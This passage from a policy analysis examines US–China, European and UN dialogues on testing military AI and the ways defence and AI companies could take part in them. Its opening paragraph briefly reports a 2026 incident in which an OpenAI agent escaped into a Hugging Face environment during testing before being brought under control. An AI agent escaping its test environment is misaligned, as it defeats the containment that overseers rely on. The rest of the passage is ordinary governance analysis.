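A reported incident in 2026 showed why such a body might be useful. According to Tsinghua CISS, an OpenAI agent escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing, and an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped bring it under control. Employees of OpenAI and Hugging Face had signed the 2023 proceedings. The incident was not military, but it involved more than one company and a Chinese model, so a purely American reporting system might have missed part of what happened.

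The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. It resembles the hotline from the Berkeley workshop, but the idea was common by then, and there is no public evidence that the channel originated there.

### A meeting with officials and a meeting with Chinese experts

AI companies also took part in two other private meetings in 2023. On 25 October the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, to a roundtable with policy experts and business leaders in San Francisco. They discussed AI safety, possible arms control and confidence-building measures, according to the institute's *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, and the institute named no companies.

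The roundtable had a more direct route to policy than most Track 2 dialogues. Stewart's bureau worked on the subject, and the institute says conversations like this one inform the State Department's position. The institute had earlier worked with the same bureau on AI in nuclear command, and three of the people who wrote the Berkeley proceedings had helped write the resulting report. But the roundtable brought an American official together with American industry, so Stewart could learn from it what companies feared or thought feasible, but not how China carried out its testing.

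Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere did meet Chinese experts at two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the newspaper relied on several people with knowledge of the talks, and governments knew about the talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend.

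These accounts all depend on the Financial Times report, and none describes a discussion of how armed forces test AI. The topics included misinformation and threats to social cohesion. Even so, Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, called the talks "covert" and described Tsinghua as "CCP-backed". A company invited to discuss weapons with Chinese experts could reasonably expect worse press coverage.

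OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts in July and published ideas on international security with Western colleagues in August. Nobody has reported that either company discussed military AI with Chinese experts. Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes US–China Track 2 dialogues on AI, has since urged the US government to draw on AI developers' expertise in its talks with the Chinese government, while watching for the developers' commercial interests.

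The Chinese companies' absence from Geneva also meant that only one side's developers attended. Those companies have worked publicly with American firms on a less sensitive subject, security standards for large language models. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes a coalition, under a Geneva-based body, in which Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to develop these standards.

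## United Nations and summit meetings that bring in industry

Companies attend large international meetings on military AI, including several run by United Nations bodies, but the field has no exact equivalent of the coalition on language-model security.

These meetings have a much larger audience than a closed dialogue between two countries. If an American expert tells the Tsinghua team in Munich that a system fails in fog, about 40 people hear it, all chosen by the conveners. At a summit, the same remark could reach 80 delegations, the press and the manufacturer's competitors, so speakers have good reason to keep to generalities. But summits also let countries that only buy military AI question the people who make it, and a company can defend its presence more easily by pointing to a public invitation.

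### UNIDIR's roundtable and conferences

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, funded by voluntary contributions. It does research and brings people together, but it cannot negotiate on anyone's behalf. In 2024 it launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), an expert forum whose collaborators include Tsinghua's CISS. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) sets out priority areas for RAISE and for that year's summit on military AI in Seoul.

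UNIDIR then used the roundtable's network to start a public conference, first held in March 2025. According to UNIDIR (2026), the conference was meant to bring together two groups that had usually discussed military AI separately, one focusing on law and global norms and the other on technical design and corporate governance. The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, added technical sessions, demonstrations and posters. UNIDIR lists "industry leaders" among the attendees but does not name their companies.

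The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, ran a smaller series in 2025 with South Korean funding. It was meant to let states talk to industry, researchers and campaigners. Two public webinars drew 205 and 187 people. Half came from member states, 30 percent from civil society and 20 percent from international organisations, according to UNODA's *Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues* (2025). These shares total 100 percent with no category for companies, so either hardly any attended or UNODA counted them under another heading.

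A third meeting, for 33 delegates, followed the Chatham House Rule. UNODA's summary of the series includes sensible advice on testing, much of it close to the INHR and CNAS white paper, but does not attribute any practice to a particular country. Participants thought that mixed meetings could build trust and transparency, but that narrowly focused ones tended to produce more useful results.

### What states said they would accept

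At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from selected states to score possible confidence-building measures for AI from 1 (none) to 4 (high), first for acceptability (whether the measure was politically feasible) and then for impact (how much good it would do). *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024) reports the average scores, some of which are shown below.

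| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly promising to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Track 2 exchanges between scientific and academic experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publishing good practices for testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for the most dangerous uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publishing how a state conducts legal reviews of weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
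| A code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A new UN group of governmental experts | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found Track 2 exchanges easier to accept than almost any step that would commit their governments, but expected more from talks between militaries. That assessment is fair, since Track 2 talks appeal mainly because they are not binding. The proposed expert group ranked last for both acceptability and expected results. Puscas suggests that delegates feared duplicating other processes, and that small delegations doubted they could staff another one. A few delegates still gave high scores to the idea of new international mechanisms.

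The survey supports few conclusions beyond this. The delegates came from every UN regional group, but UNIDIR had selected the states, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The report does not give the number of voters. If there were 20, two people moving up one step would raise an average by 0.1, so the small differences in the table are not meaningful. The full-point gap between Track 2 exchanges and the expert group is harder to dismiss, because closing it would require every voter to move one step.

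The Track 2 question was also narrower than its score suggests. It came under the heading of civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity, and its examples were sharing practices for incident reporting and red teaming. A delegate could support that and still object to retired generals meeting in Munich to discuss drones. A diplomat can also give a high score to publishing test practices without consequence, whatever the defence ministry at home thinks of it.

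In the discussion, some delegates argued against small groups. They feared that each group would develop its own understanding of standards and risks, which would then be "impossible" to extend to everyone else. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, produced two definitions of "loss of control," and a third country's navy that adopted either one could still misread one of the two powers. But those delegates were probably too pessimistic, because a small group that records its disagreements makes the larger group's work easier.

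### The summits on responsible military AI

The Dutch government started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the Dutch wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to involve more than governments. Seoul hosted the second summit, and A Coruña, Spain, hosted the third on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

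Five regional consultations in 2025 prepared for the A Coruña summit. They included a table-top exercise on what a military should ask for before it buys an AI system. Participants ranked the assurances they would want for electronic warfare equipment, swarms of surveillance drones and decision-support software. Procurement is a good way to raise the subject of testing, because a buyer can ask a supplier for evidence without implying wrongdoing. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants in every region had come to see structured engagement with industry as necessary rather than optional for putting principles into practice.

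About 1,200 people and more than 80 delegations attended the summit itself, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. The governments considered a 20-point declaration on matters such as human oversight, clear chains of command and training. Although it was not binding, neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

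At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) held a separate closed roundtable for industry representatives, again under the Chatham House Rule. Participants discussed how companies see the risks, how customers might misuse their products, and where the checks on those products fall short. UNIDIR (2026) names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as participating collaborators but does not list the other participants, so it is unclear whether drone makers or the developers of the leading AI models attended.

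This was a closed meeting within a public international summit on responsible AI. A company could publicize its attendance at the summit and still discuss its failures without journalists present. The format seems to suit firms well, but it does less for rival governments, since nothing public indicates that any government representative heard what the companies said.

UNIDIR also met a delegation from CISS in A Coruña and discussed CISS's dialogue with Brookings and good practice in confidence-building. China had declined to sign the declaration, but an unofficial Chinese institution could still exchange views with a UN one.

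### Voluntary guidelines for companies

At the summit, UNIDIR and the human rights office launched a project to develop what they call a framework of responsible behaviour for industry. The guidelines are still being written, and UNIDIR is looking for more companies to help.

The guidelines will be voluntary. According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, they will give companies a common baseline and governments a clearer idea of what responsible procurement looks like. UNIDIR reasons that a company's decisions about design, data, testing, and maintenance after delivery can affect how reliable a system is and whom it harms. The guidelines will also build on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should already look for harm their products may do to people and prevent or reduce it.

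Guidelines on these four subjects would probably call for the supplier of the frigate software that mistook a fishing boat for an attack craft to record which kinds of boat its training data contained. The supplier would also test the software on small boats without transponders, or tell the navy that it had not. After the misidentification, it would look for the cause and warn every other navy that had bought the same version. The guidelines could make an accident less likely, but they would not help Beijing understand one that happened, because the supplier would not have to tell Beijing anything.

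The guidelines are voluntary and easy to ignore, so they are most likely to influence companies if defence ministries make following them a condition of contracts. This would work best in countries that buy from several competing suppliers, and hardly at all where one company has what the military wants and can dictate terms.

Companies that help write the guidelines do not commit to anything by doing so, and UNIDIR stresses that contributing does not imply endorsement. Some contributors have asked UNIDIR not to list them. If any of these are companies, they may be worried about the "killer robots" label or a customer's reaction. Anonymous contributors at least get no publicity from taking part, but readers of the finished text will be unable to tell whether a gap in it was introduced by someone who profits from it.

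### Three days in Geneva

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to hold "informal exchanges" on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed the resolution. It passed with 167 states in favor, five abstaining, and five against, including the United States and Russia.

Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the bargaining over the meeting in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Some delegations wanted an assurance that the meeting would not prejudice their later positions, and one wanted it to have no official status. Someone suggested a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was vague enough for nearly everyone to accept. The UN does not usually broadcast such meetings, and this one only had to produce a factual summary. Even so, Ong writes that it was the most formal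 process on military AI the UN had held.

The resolution, as quoted by UNODA, opened the meeting to the "full participation" of all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots delivered, or at least prepared, a statement for the closing discussion of next steps. Privacy International, which also campaigns, did the same for the session on possible rules with its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

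UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three company representatives among the 18 experts scheduled for the main sessions. Arif Furkan Mendi of HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence software firm, was to speak in the session on current trends, Michael Karimian of Microsoft in the session on design and testing, and Rahul Singh of ideaForge, an Indian drone maker, in the session on buying, operating and retiring systems. For the last day, UNODA also invited industry to demonstrate products that strengthen peace and security.

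The programme also included veterans of the unofficial dialogues. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had dealt with problems of terminology for years in the Brookings talks, was to open the session on that subject, where delegates considered whether engineers and diplomats mean the same thing by the same words. Netta Goussac, who had argued for the China-Europe dialogue in 2023, was to speak alongside Singh. Such participants can bring ideas from closed talks in Munich to more than a hundred governments without either side's government having to adopt them first.

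In the session on testing, UNODA invited delegations to explain how they evaluate military AI, how they judge whether it is reliable and lawful, and what the limits of their tests are. Klare's account of the three days covers a wide discussion of risks and possible remedies, from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. It does not mention any state that described its own tests in detail, which is unsurprising because every other state was entitled to listen.

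The United States did not attend, so participants discussed Maven, the American targeting system, without a US official there to explain it or correct them. China attended, supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, according to Just Security. Microsoft was on the programme but, as a supplier, could not answer for the Pentagon.

Russia attended despite its vote. It submitted a working paper, called the REAIM summits "destructive", and said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. The United States objects to any such process at the UN, so Russia was unlikely to have to act on this offer.

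Ong had warned beforehand that states could not speak credibly about what military AI can do unless they sent the officials who buy and use it as well as diplomats and lawyers. Ong thought that if the UN meetings disappointed, defence ministries might cooperate more easily at defence conferences, where people do not start by asking what to restrict. The ministries would probably make more progress on testing there, but the group would be narrower, with fewer people whose job is to ask whether a system should exist.

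### What followed

Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. By contrast, delegates in 2024 gave a new expert group a score of only 2.5. The proposals differ somewhat, because UN expert groups usually have limited membership. The states could also have changed their minds after two years of war in which AI helped to choose targets.

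On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a further resolution, which 171 states supported. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. In the committee's debate the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

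Three weeks later, states in the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to spend two more years working on the elements of a possible accord, without promising that it would be binding. The talks had already gone on for more than a decade, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules. "Diplomats are very slow," the Brazilian ambassador told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

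Companies will have more UN and summit meetings to attend. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, and UNIDIR opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security during the June exchanges. Neither the meetings nor the centre can yet require a state or a company to disclose anything.

### Helsing and Stop Killer Robots on one panel

The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, put a weapons company and its critics on the same panel in Norway on 26 June 2025. Benjamin Tallis spoke for Helsing, the German maker of military AI and drones, by video from Berlin. Gerald Folkvord of Amnesty International Norway spoke for the Stop Killer Robots movement. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) has the transcript.

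Tallis argued that democracies are in an AI arms race with authoritarian states and would be far worse off if they lost it. He also argued that autonomy in weapons is nothing new, because commanders have always delegated limited authority to subordinates, and anyone who fires a missile beyond visual range delegates some authority to the missile. He also cited the anti-tank mines of the 1980s. He said Helsing invests in AI that can account for its actions and stays within set limits, and that the company regards ethics as a competitive advantage. He added that more sensors should make weapons more precise.

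Folkvord mainly objected that a machine which decides who lives and dies violates human dignity, however accurate it is. He also rejected the comparison with earlier weapons, because a commander who fires a missile remains responsible for the result even if he or she delegates the aiming. He asked who would be responsible if a killer robot broke international law, and suspected that some people like autonomous weapons because they make atrocities harder to see.

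Folkvord made the stronger argument about responsibility. No one has ever held a mine legally responsible for the harm it caused, and mines are a poor precedent because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Tallis was right that autonomy comes in degrees and that the details of a battlefield matter. He pointed out that few civilians can move between the front lines in Ukraine, where armies are trying out semi-autonomous targeting. That lowers the risk to civilians there. It would be useful to know what such a system does when the front moves into a village, and whether its makers have tested for that.

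Nobody questioned Tallis, because the session had eight speakers in one hour and the moderator had to close it without any discussion. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE had raised the most relevant doubts. She said that most militaries buy AI systems instead of building them, and that the systems have often learned from data that only roughly resemble the conditions of use, so they may "fail silently". IEEE has written a procurement standard to help buyers question vendors' claims. It would have been more useful for Kaspersen to spend ten minutes questioning Tallis about Helsing's tests than for the panel to give another round of opening statements.

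During the panel, Peixi Xu, a professor in Beijing, said he understood the official Chinese view to be that China would accept a total ban on these weapons if Britain, the United States and Russia did. The condition is unlikely to be met, and Xu was not speaking for the government. But unlike remarks in closed dialogues, his is on the public record, so an American official can read it and ask a Chinese official whether it is true.

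Helsing, which advertises its military work anyway, lost nothing by appearing, as far as anyone can tell.

### When a company pays for the forum

Microsoft helps fund UNIDIR's programme on security and technology, along with the governments of Germany, Italy, Norway and several other countries. The programme runs the roundtable, carried out the survey and is helping to develop the guidelines for industry, to which Microsoft also contributes. The report on the regional consultations concluded that engagement with industry was necessary. In it, Afina thanks Karimian, who was to speak on testing in Geneva, and others for their support and reviews.

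Nothing suggests that Microsoft dictated that conclusion. Spain and South Korea paid for the study, and delegates in five regions expressed similar views. Readers can question Microsoft's influence because UNIDIR discloses its funders. The governments that support UNIDIR also have interests, since they buy weapons and some export them.

A funder seldom needs to change an institute's findings, because it can do more by influencing which questions the institute studies. An institute that depends partly on a technology company may be more inclined to ask how firms should behave when they sell AI to armies than whether they should sell it at all, or whether they should pay compensation when it kills the wrong people. Companies prefer voluntary guidelines, but these may also be the only option while the major powers refuse binding rules, so it is hard to tell how much the funding matters.

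Refusing money from AI companies would make these meetings harder to fund. UNODA ended its 2025 series by appealing for funds for the next one, and an institute that depends on voluntary contributions cannot turn away many donors. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue runs without money from AI companies, but private foundations fund it and it is much smaller than a global conference.

Excluding companies would do more harm than including them. Intergovernmental bodies have usually been forums for states, which made sense when states built the weapons. As David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has pointed out, no state has a monopoly on AI. If only diplomats attend a meeting about testing, most of the speakers will have no experience of testing, and their ministries may depend on a supplier for the test results.

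Companies can take part in a forum without funding it. The General Assembly opened the June exchanges to industry by resolution, so companies did not have to pay for the meeting to speak at it. A forum that can find money elsewhere has little reason to take it from firms whose tests it wants to examine. If it has to take their money, it should at least keep them from reviewing its conclusions about them.

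## How the dialogues differ, and how one could include companies

A dialogue on testing military AI would ideally include officials from rival countries and the engineers who supply their armed forces. As far as the public record shows, American and Chinese officials have not discussed testing with such engineers in any of the forums below.

| Forum and convener | Track | Officials | Companies | Confidentiality | Output | Known uptake |
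|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue (Brookings, Tsinghua) | 2 | None identified | None identified | Few names, short summaries | Two sets of glossaries, signed papers | Members credit it with helping the 2024 nuclear statement; unproven |
| Trilateral dialogue (INHR, CNAS) | 2 | Mostly former officials | People with corporate backgrounds, firms unnamed | Few names | 22 testing practices | None |
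| China–Europe dialogue (Tsinghua, HD) | 2 | Some staff of state institutions | Mentioned, unnamed | Some names, short summaries | Two accident scenarios, general advice | None |
| 2023 workshop (OpenAI, Berkeley) | Mixed, no Chinese institution named | Present, unnamed | Host and authors | Authors named, others anonymous | List of confidence-building measures | None traced to it |
| RAISE (UNIDIR, Microsoft) | Mixed, close to 1.5 | A few from smaller powers | Partner and members | Most members named | Six priorities, a yearly conference | None traced to it |
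| REAIM summits (host governments) | 1, with outsiders | National delegations | Speakers, closed roundtable | Mostly public | Non-binding declarations | 35 of 85 countries signed in 2026 |
| UN exchanges, 2026 (UNODA) | 1, with outsiders | National delegations | Invited, three on the programme | Not usually broadcast | Factual summary | A further UN dialogue |

The last column favours government-run forums because their influence is easier to trace. When states meet at the UN and then vote to hold another UN meeting, the link is clear, but an idea from a Track 2 meeting may reach a ministry without any record of where it came from.

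The dialogues in which Chinese and Western experts discuss weapons at length disclose the least about company involvement. RAISE comes closest to bringing companies together with such experts. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists people from Microsoft, Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defence business and two smaller firms, Cassi AI and Advai. It also lists Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a scholar from the Russian foreign ministry's academy, and officials from the Netherlands, Kenya and Singapore. Some firms are therefore willing to be named alongside Chinese and Russian participants in a forum on military AI. But the list includes no American or Chinese official and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though some members have chosen to remain unlisted.

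An open invitation does not seem enough to attract the larger firms. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, report that most of the big technology companies in the military market did not actively take part in the UN exchanges, although industry could attend. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found a similar gap in Track 2 talks on AI, where most participants came from foreign policy and the military. Sun Chenghao belongs to both of Tsinghua's dialogues and had seen the problem firsthand.

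A civilian dialogue shows that American and Chinese business people can meet under their own names. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) followed four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and lists the members of both delegations. The American delegation included an insurance executive, an investor and a vice president of a technology trade association, and the Chinese delegation included the secretary of China's semiconductor association. The American list had no AI developer, even though the subject was trade and technology rather than weapons. The participants recommended including AI companies.

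### Choices an organiser has to make

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which gives advice to organisers. The three researchers had in mind meetings of American and Chinese technical experts on the dangers of very advanced AI. They drew on Track 2 handbooks, three precedents including Pugwash, and their own judgement. The handbooks mostly deal with violent conflict and the researchers had little experience of AI dialogues, so the recommendations are educated guesses, but they are still the most detailed set available.

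They firmly recommend not disclosing who said what, but are undecided about whether to disclose who attended. Secrecy protects participants from political attack. They note that in the 1960s the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear of seeming to deal with communist stooges. But Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought the presence of journalists had kept it from looking like a secretive meeting of scientists.

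Their compromise is to publish the names of people who benefit from being named and to state openly that the list is incomplete. UNIDIR already does this. If companies take part, the organiser should also publish how many unnamed participants work for firms that sell to armed forces. Readers could then judge how much influence suppliers had without any engineer being exposed.

Guest and colleagues don't think it is possible or desirable to hide the list from governments. This should reassure an American supplier, since there would be no hidden list for the Pentagon to discover later.

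They also favour a short public readout. If each country neglects a safety measure because it assumes the other will neglect it too, a public statement that experts on both sides want the measure could weaken that excuse. The statement would not show that either army had adopted the measure.

The source of a meeting's funding can discredit it. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because Cyrus Eaton, who paid for much of it, seemed too friendly to communism. The study therefore recommends funding from foundations with no strong party ties and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish.

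It suggests neutral venues such as Singapore or Switzerland. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have often met in Munich, which is in a NATO country. Brookings (2025) gives a practical reason when it announces that one round would take place on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, which many participants attend anyway. Easy flights and visas may matter as much as neutrality.

Participants from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. However, in the figures the study cites, India was the only one of the ten countries publishing the most AI research that was not the United States, China or a clear American ally. A Chinese participant at a supposedly international meeting might therefore find that most of the other countries there are American allies. Countries that buy military equipment from both American and Chinese suppliers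 would be a good choice for a meeting about testing, because they have their own reasons to ask how each supplier tests its equipment.

Changing the participants from round to round creates more relationships but weaker ones. Brookings and Tsinghua have kept fairly consistent teams. A dialogue on testing could keep the same chairs and retired officers but change its engineers to suit the system under discussion.

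When the full group is stuck, a working group may do better. Peter Jones, whose handbook the study uses, gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who might get past a deadlock because they have all worked in submarines. Test engineers have a similar bond, since most have seen a system work well in a demonstration and then fail in the rain.

Participants still need to understand each other's terms. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that where Americans say "system", the Chinese may say "platform". The digital economy group had a harder problem, because a single Chinese word can mean either "safety" or "security". The study recommends interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages.

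### Should a dialogue avoid military topics?

Guest and colleagues also suggest not dwelling on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or finding submarines. They fear that people thinking about national security will focus on winning and lose interest in accidents that could hurt everyone. They also worry that discussing AI's dangers will mainly convince listeners of its power and make them want more of it. They say they have seen this happen repeatedly.

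The dialogues on military AI cannot follow this advice, and their record suggests it is too strict. Experts from rival countries have written glossaries, testing practices and accident scenarios together. But these groups have also moved towards biology and non-state actors, where both sides face the same danger, so the researchers were right that rivalry makes military subjects harder.

Organisers can choose military problems that would harm both countries, such as a false alarm or a misidentified ship, and leave out those in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

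Decision-support software is an awkward case because a commander may want to buy it for the same speed that worries a lawyer. The organisers should therefore ask for examples of failures and how people caught them, and refuse demonstrations of speed. They can also set the exercises in invented countries, as the INHR dialogue did, so that participants don't have to defend their own navies.

### What can go wrong

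*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) separates leaks of knowledge that helps a rival build stronger systems from leaks of information about how strong a country's systems already are. People can easily give away the second kind by accident. An engineer who mentions that her company has begun testing for a dangerous ability may lead listeners to conclude that its model has that ability. An officer who keeps asking about jamming in cold weather may reveal where his navy expects trouble.

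Guest and Williams recommend sticking to published research, general good practice and safety methods that add little to a system's power. One of their examples is research on how separately owned AI systems interact. This topic would suit military talks well, because software at one country's headquarters might treat the other country's precautions as a threat, and neither country can study that problem properly alone.

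The 2023 study considers leaks a modest risk because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who don't will keep quiet. This is true of academics, but a supplier's engineer cannot publish what she knows about a customer's system and might reveal some of it under friendly questioning. She should agree in writing with her employer beforehand on what she may say, and keep to it.

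Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants, which may limit what they can say. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer funded by the central and city governments, and saw no real American equivalent in 2023. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences also had closer government ties than the Americans, but the conferences still achieved something. Close ties can even help, because participants can get ideas to ministers more directly.

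American engineers have become less independent since 2023, as their employers have signed military contracts. Every participant should therefore declare who employs them, who pays for their work and who approved their trip. They should also explain how little influence they have at home. Otherwise a professor who praises careful testing may look dishonest when their country's army deploys an untested system.

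Outsiders may mistake participants for negotiators. A paper about weapons titled "Consensus Agreement" could lead a senator to ask who had authorised it, though the same title would be harmless on a paper about wireless standards. To reduce this risk, organisers can brief both governments before and after the meeting, as the American team did for the INHR talks, and print each side's position separately. A joint text should state on its first page that nobody who wrote it represented a government.

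Some statements will be misleading. A participant may lie, but more often an honest one is probably repeating what a ministry told them. The note-taker can mark each factual claim as published, first-hand or second-hand, and a team that will meet again in six months can check some of the claims before then. Anyone who briefs a minister on a rival's tests should not present second-hand claims as established.

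The most likely harm may be that talk takes the place of action, which the 2023 study does not include. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that nobody wants "a conversation for its own sake". Yet a pleasant and interesting dialogue can continue for years without changing anything, while a government or company points to it as proof of good intentions. The conveners can make this less likely by sending each round's main question to a named office and opening the next round with the reply. If two rounds in a row bring no reply, they should change the question or end the dialogue.

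### Four ways to bring companies in

The simplest way to include companies is to invite their engineers as individuals. People from AI companies signed the 2023 workshop proceedings on that basis. This reduces companies' fear of the "killer robots" label, because the company is not a participant and the engineers' names can stay private. It also allows the most candour. However, the engineers are still bound by export controls and their promises to customers, and they will usually still need their employer's permission.

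The arrangement loses some credibility because an engineer who knows one model well may know nothing about how the company sells it. It can also leave the two sides unevenly matched, as in Geneva in 2023, when staff of American developers met Chinese academics. If the participant list leaks, a company can protect itself by disowning its employee, which is hard on her.

Companies can instead attend briefly as technical briefers. A company could send an employee for a morning to explain, using published results, how a type of model fails. The employee would answer questions and leave before the policy discussion began. This takes little time, gives competitors no new information and involves no agreement that could raise concerns under competition law. The employee can take questions that go beyond published work back to the company, which can reply in writing after its lawyers have reviewed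 them.

Briefers are less candid in this format, because a prepared briefing can easily become a sales pitch. The chair should ask them in advance to cover failures, and cancel the slot if the slides describe only successes. The organisers should also find one briefer from each country, or participants will examine only one side's products.

Companies could also meet in a separate industry track. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office tried this with their closed roundtable at the 2026 summit in Spain. The digital economy group proposed something similar for the United States and China, a dialogue on "loss of control" between leading AI developers and safety experts, shielded from political pressure between the two countries. A separate track excludes retired generals and avoids most of the embarrassment. It doesn't solve the problems of competition law and trade secrets, and may make both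 worse by bringing competitors together.

The main drawback of an industry meeting is that the military experts hear only a summary of it. An engineer might report that officers ignored her system's warnings in four trials out of ten, but the companies may reduce this to "human factors require further attention" in the text they agree on. A trade association can protect its members even better, because it speaks for many firms without exposing any of them, but it has probably never tested a model.

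Fourth, companies could host or pay for the forum. The host can influence the agenda, the guest list and the published text, which removes many of a legal department's worries. Hosting also helps attract participants. Afina and Persi Paoli report that the first RAISE meeting, which UNIDIR led in partnership with Microsoft, drew mainly industry and researchers, with a few government representatives. However, hosting is the most visible form of participation, so it does little to reassure a firm that fears the label or its customers' reaction.

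Of the ways to include companies, accepting their funding does the most harm to a dialogue's balance and credibility. Eaton's money damaged Pugwash even though he had no AI to sell. Joris and colleagues warn that the many initiatives on "responsible" and "ethical" military AI may distract from obligations that already bind states under human rights law. If a supplier pays for a forum, its organisers have an extra temptation to prefer those softer terms. However, Chinese and Russian scholars did join RAISE, so the damage may be smaller for a broad forum under a UN institute than for a bilateral meeting about weapons.

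Talks about testing would probably work best with a mix of company briefers and a few engineers attending as individuals. The briefers provide material their companies stand behind, and the engineers can explain what it leaves out. An industry track is worth adding only if someone from it also answers the military group's questions in person. Companies should host or fund the talks only when no other money is available.

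None of the four ways deals with what is probably an American supplier's greatest fear in 2026, the anger of the Pentagon.

### What changes when officials attend

A Pentagon official could remove that fear by attending, because the Pentagon could hardly punish a supplier for joining a meeting that its own official had joined. Officials also know which questions their ministry could answer. Their presence would give companies access that the official US–China talks may not offer. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to an "intergovernmental" dialogue on AI, and Edelman notes that this word generally means companies are not invited.

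But engineers can speak less freely when officials attend. An engineer who thinks her customer's tests are poor has to say so in front of the customer. Chinese engineers would have the same difficulty with an officer from the People's Liberation Army. A careless technical remark is also more serious when a foreign official hears it, and if the participant list leaked, the presence of serving officers would make the dialogue look much more like a weapons meeting.

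The forum would also depend on political permission. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) reports that the Pentagon suspended its participation in think-tank events in July 2025. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) reports a Pentagon spokesman's statement that the public affairs office would vet every event to which defence officials were invited. The Australian Naval Institute published a complaint by Rory Medcalf, a security scholar in Canberra, about the cancellation of a dialogue with Australia, a close ally. A meeting with Chinese officers would be harder to approve.

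Other Track 1.5 talks with China have continued. One dialogue held its third round in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The Chinese participants MLex mentions include government agencies, but the only American one is the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation. If only one side sent officials, the other side's experts would be giving information to a foreign government and getting none from their own.

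Open support from governments on both sides is a better basis. The Sino-European Cyber Dialogue, a Track 1.5 forum, had the backing of the Chinese government and several European governments and had met eight times by September 2019, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that co-hosted it. The 42 participants in the eighth round included officials and scholars from both sides.

Officials are most useful to companies before the meeting, when they give permission, and near its end, when they hear the results. Their presence does the most harm during the session where engineers compare failures.

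### A two-day meeting on decision-support systems

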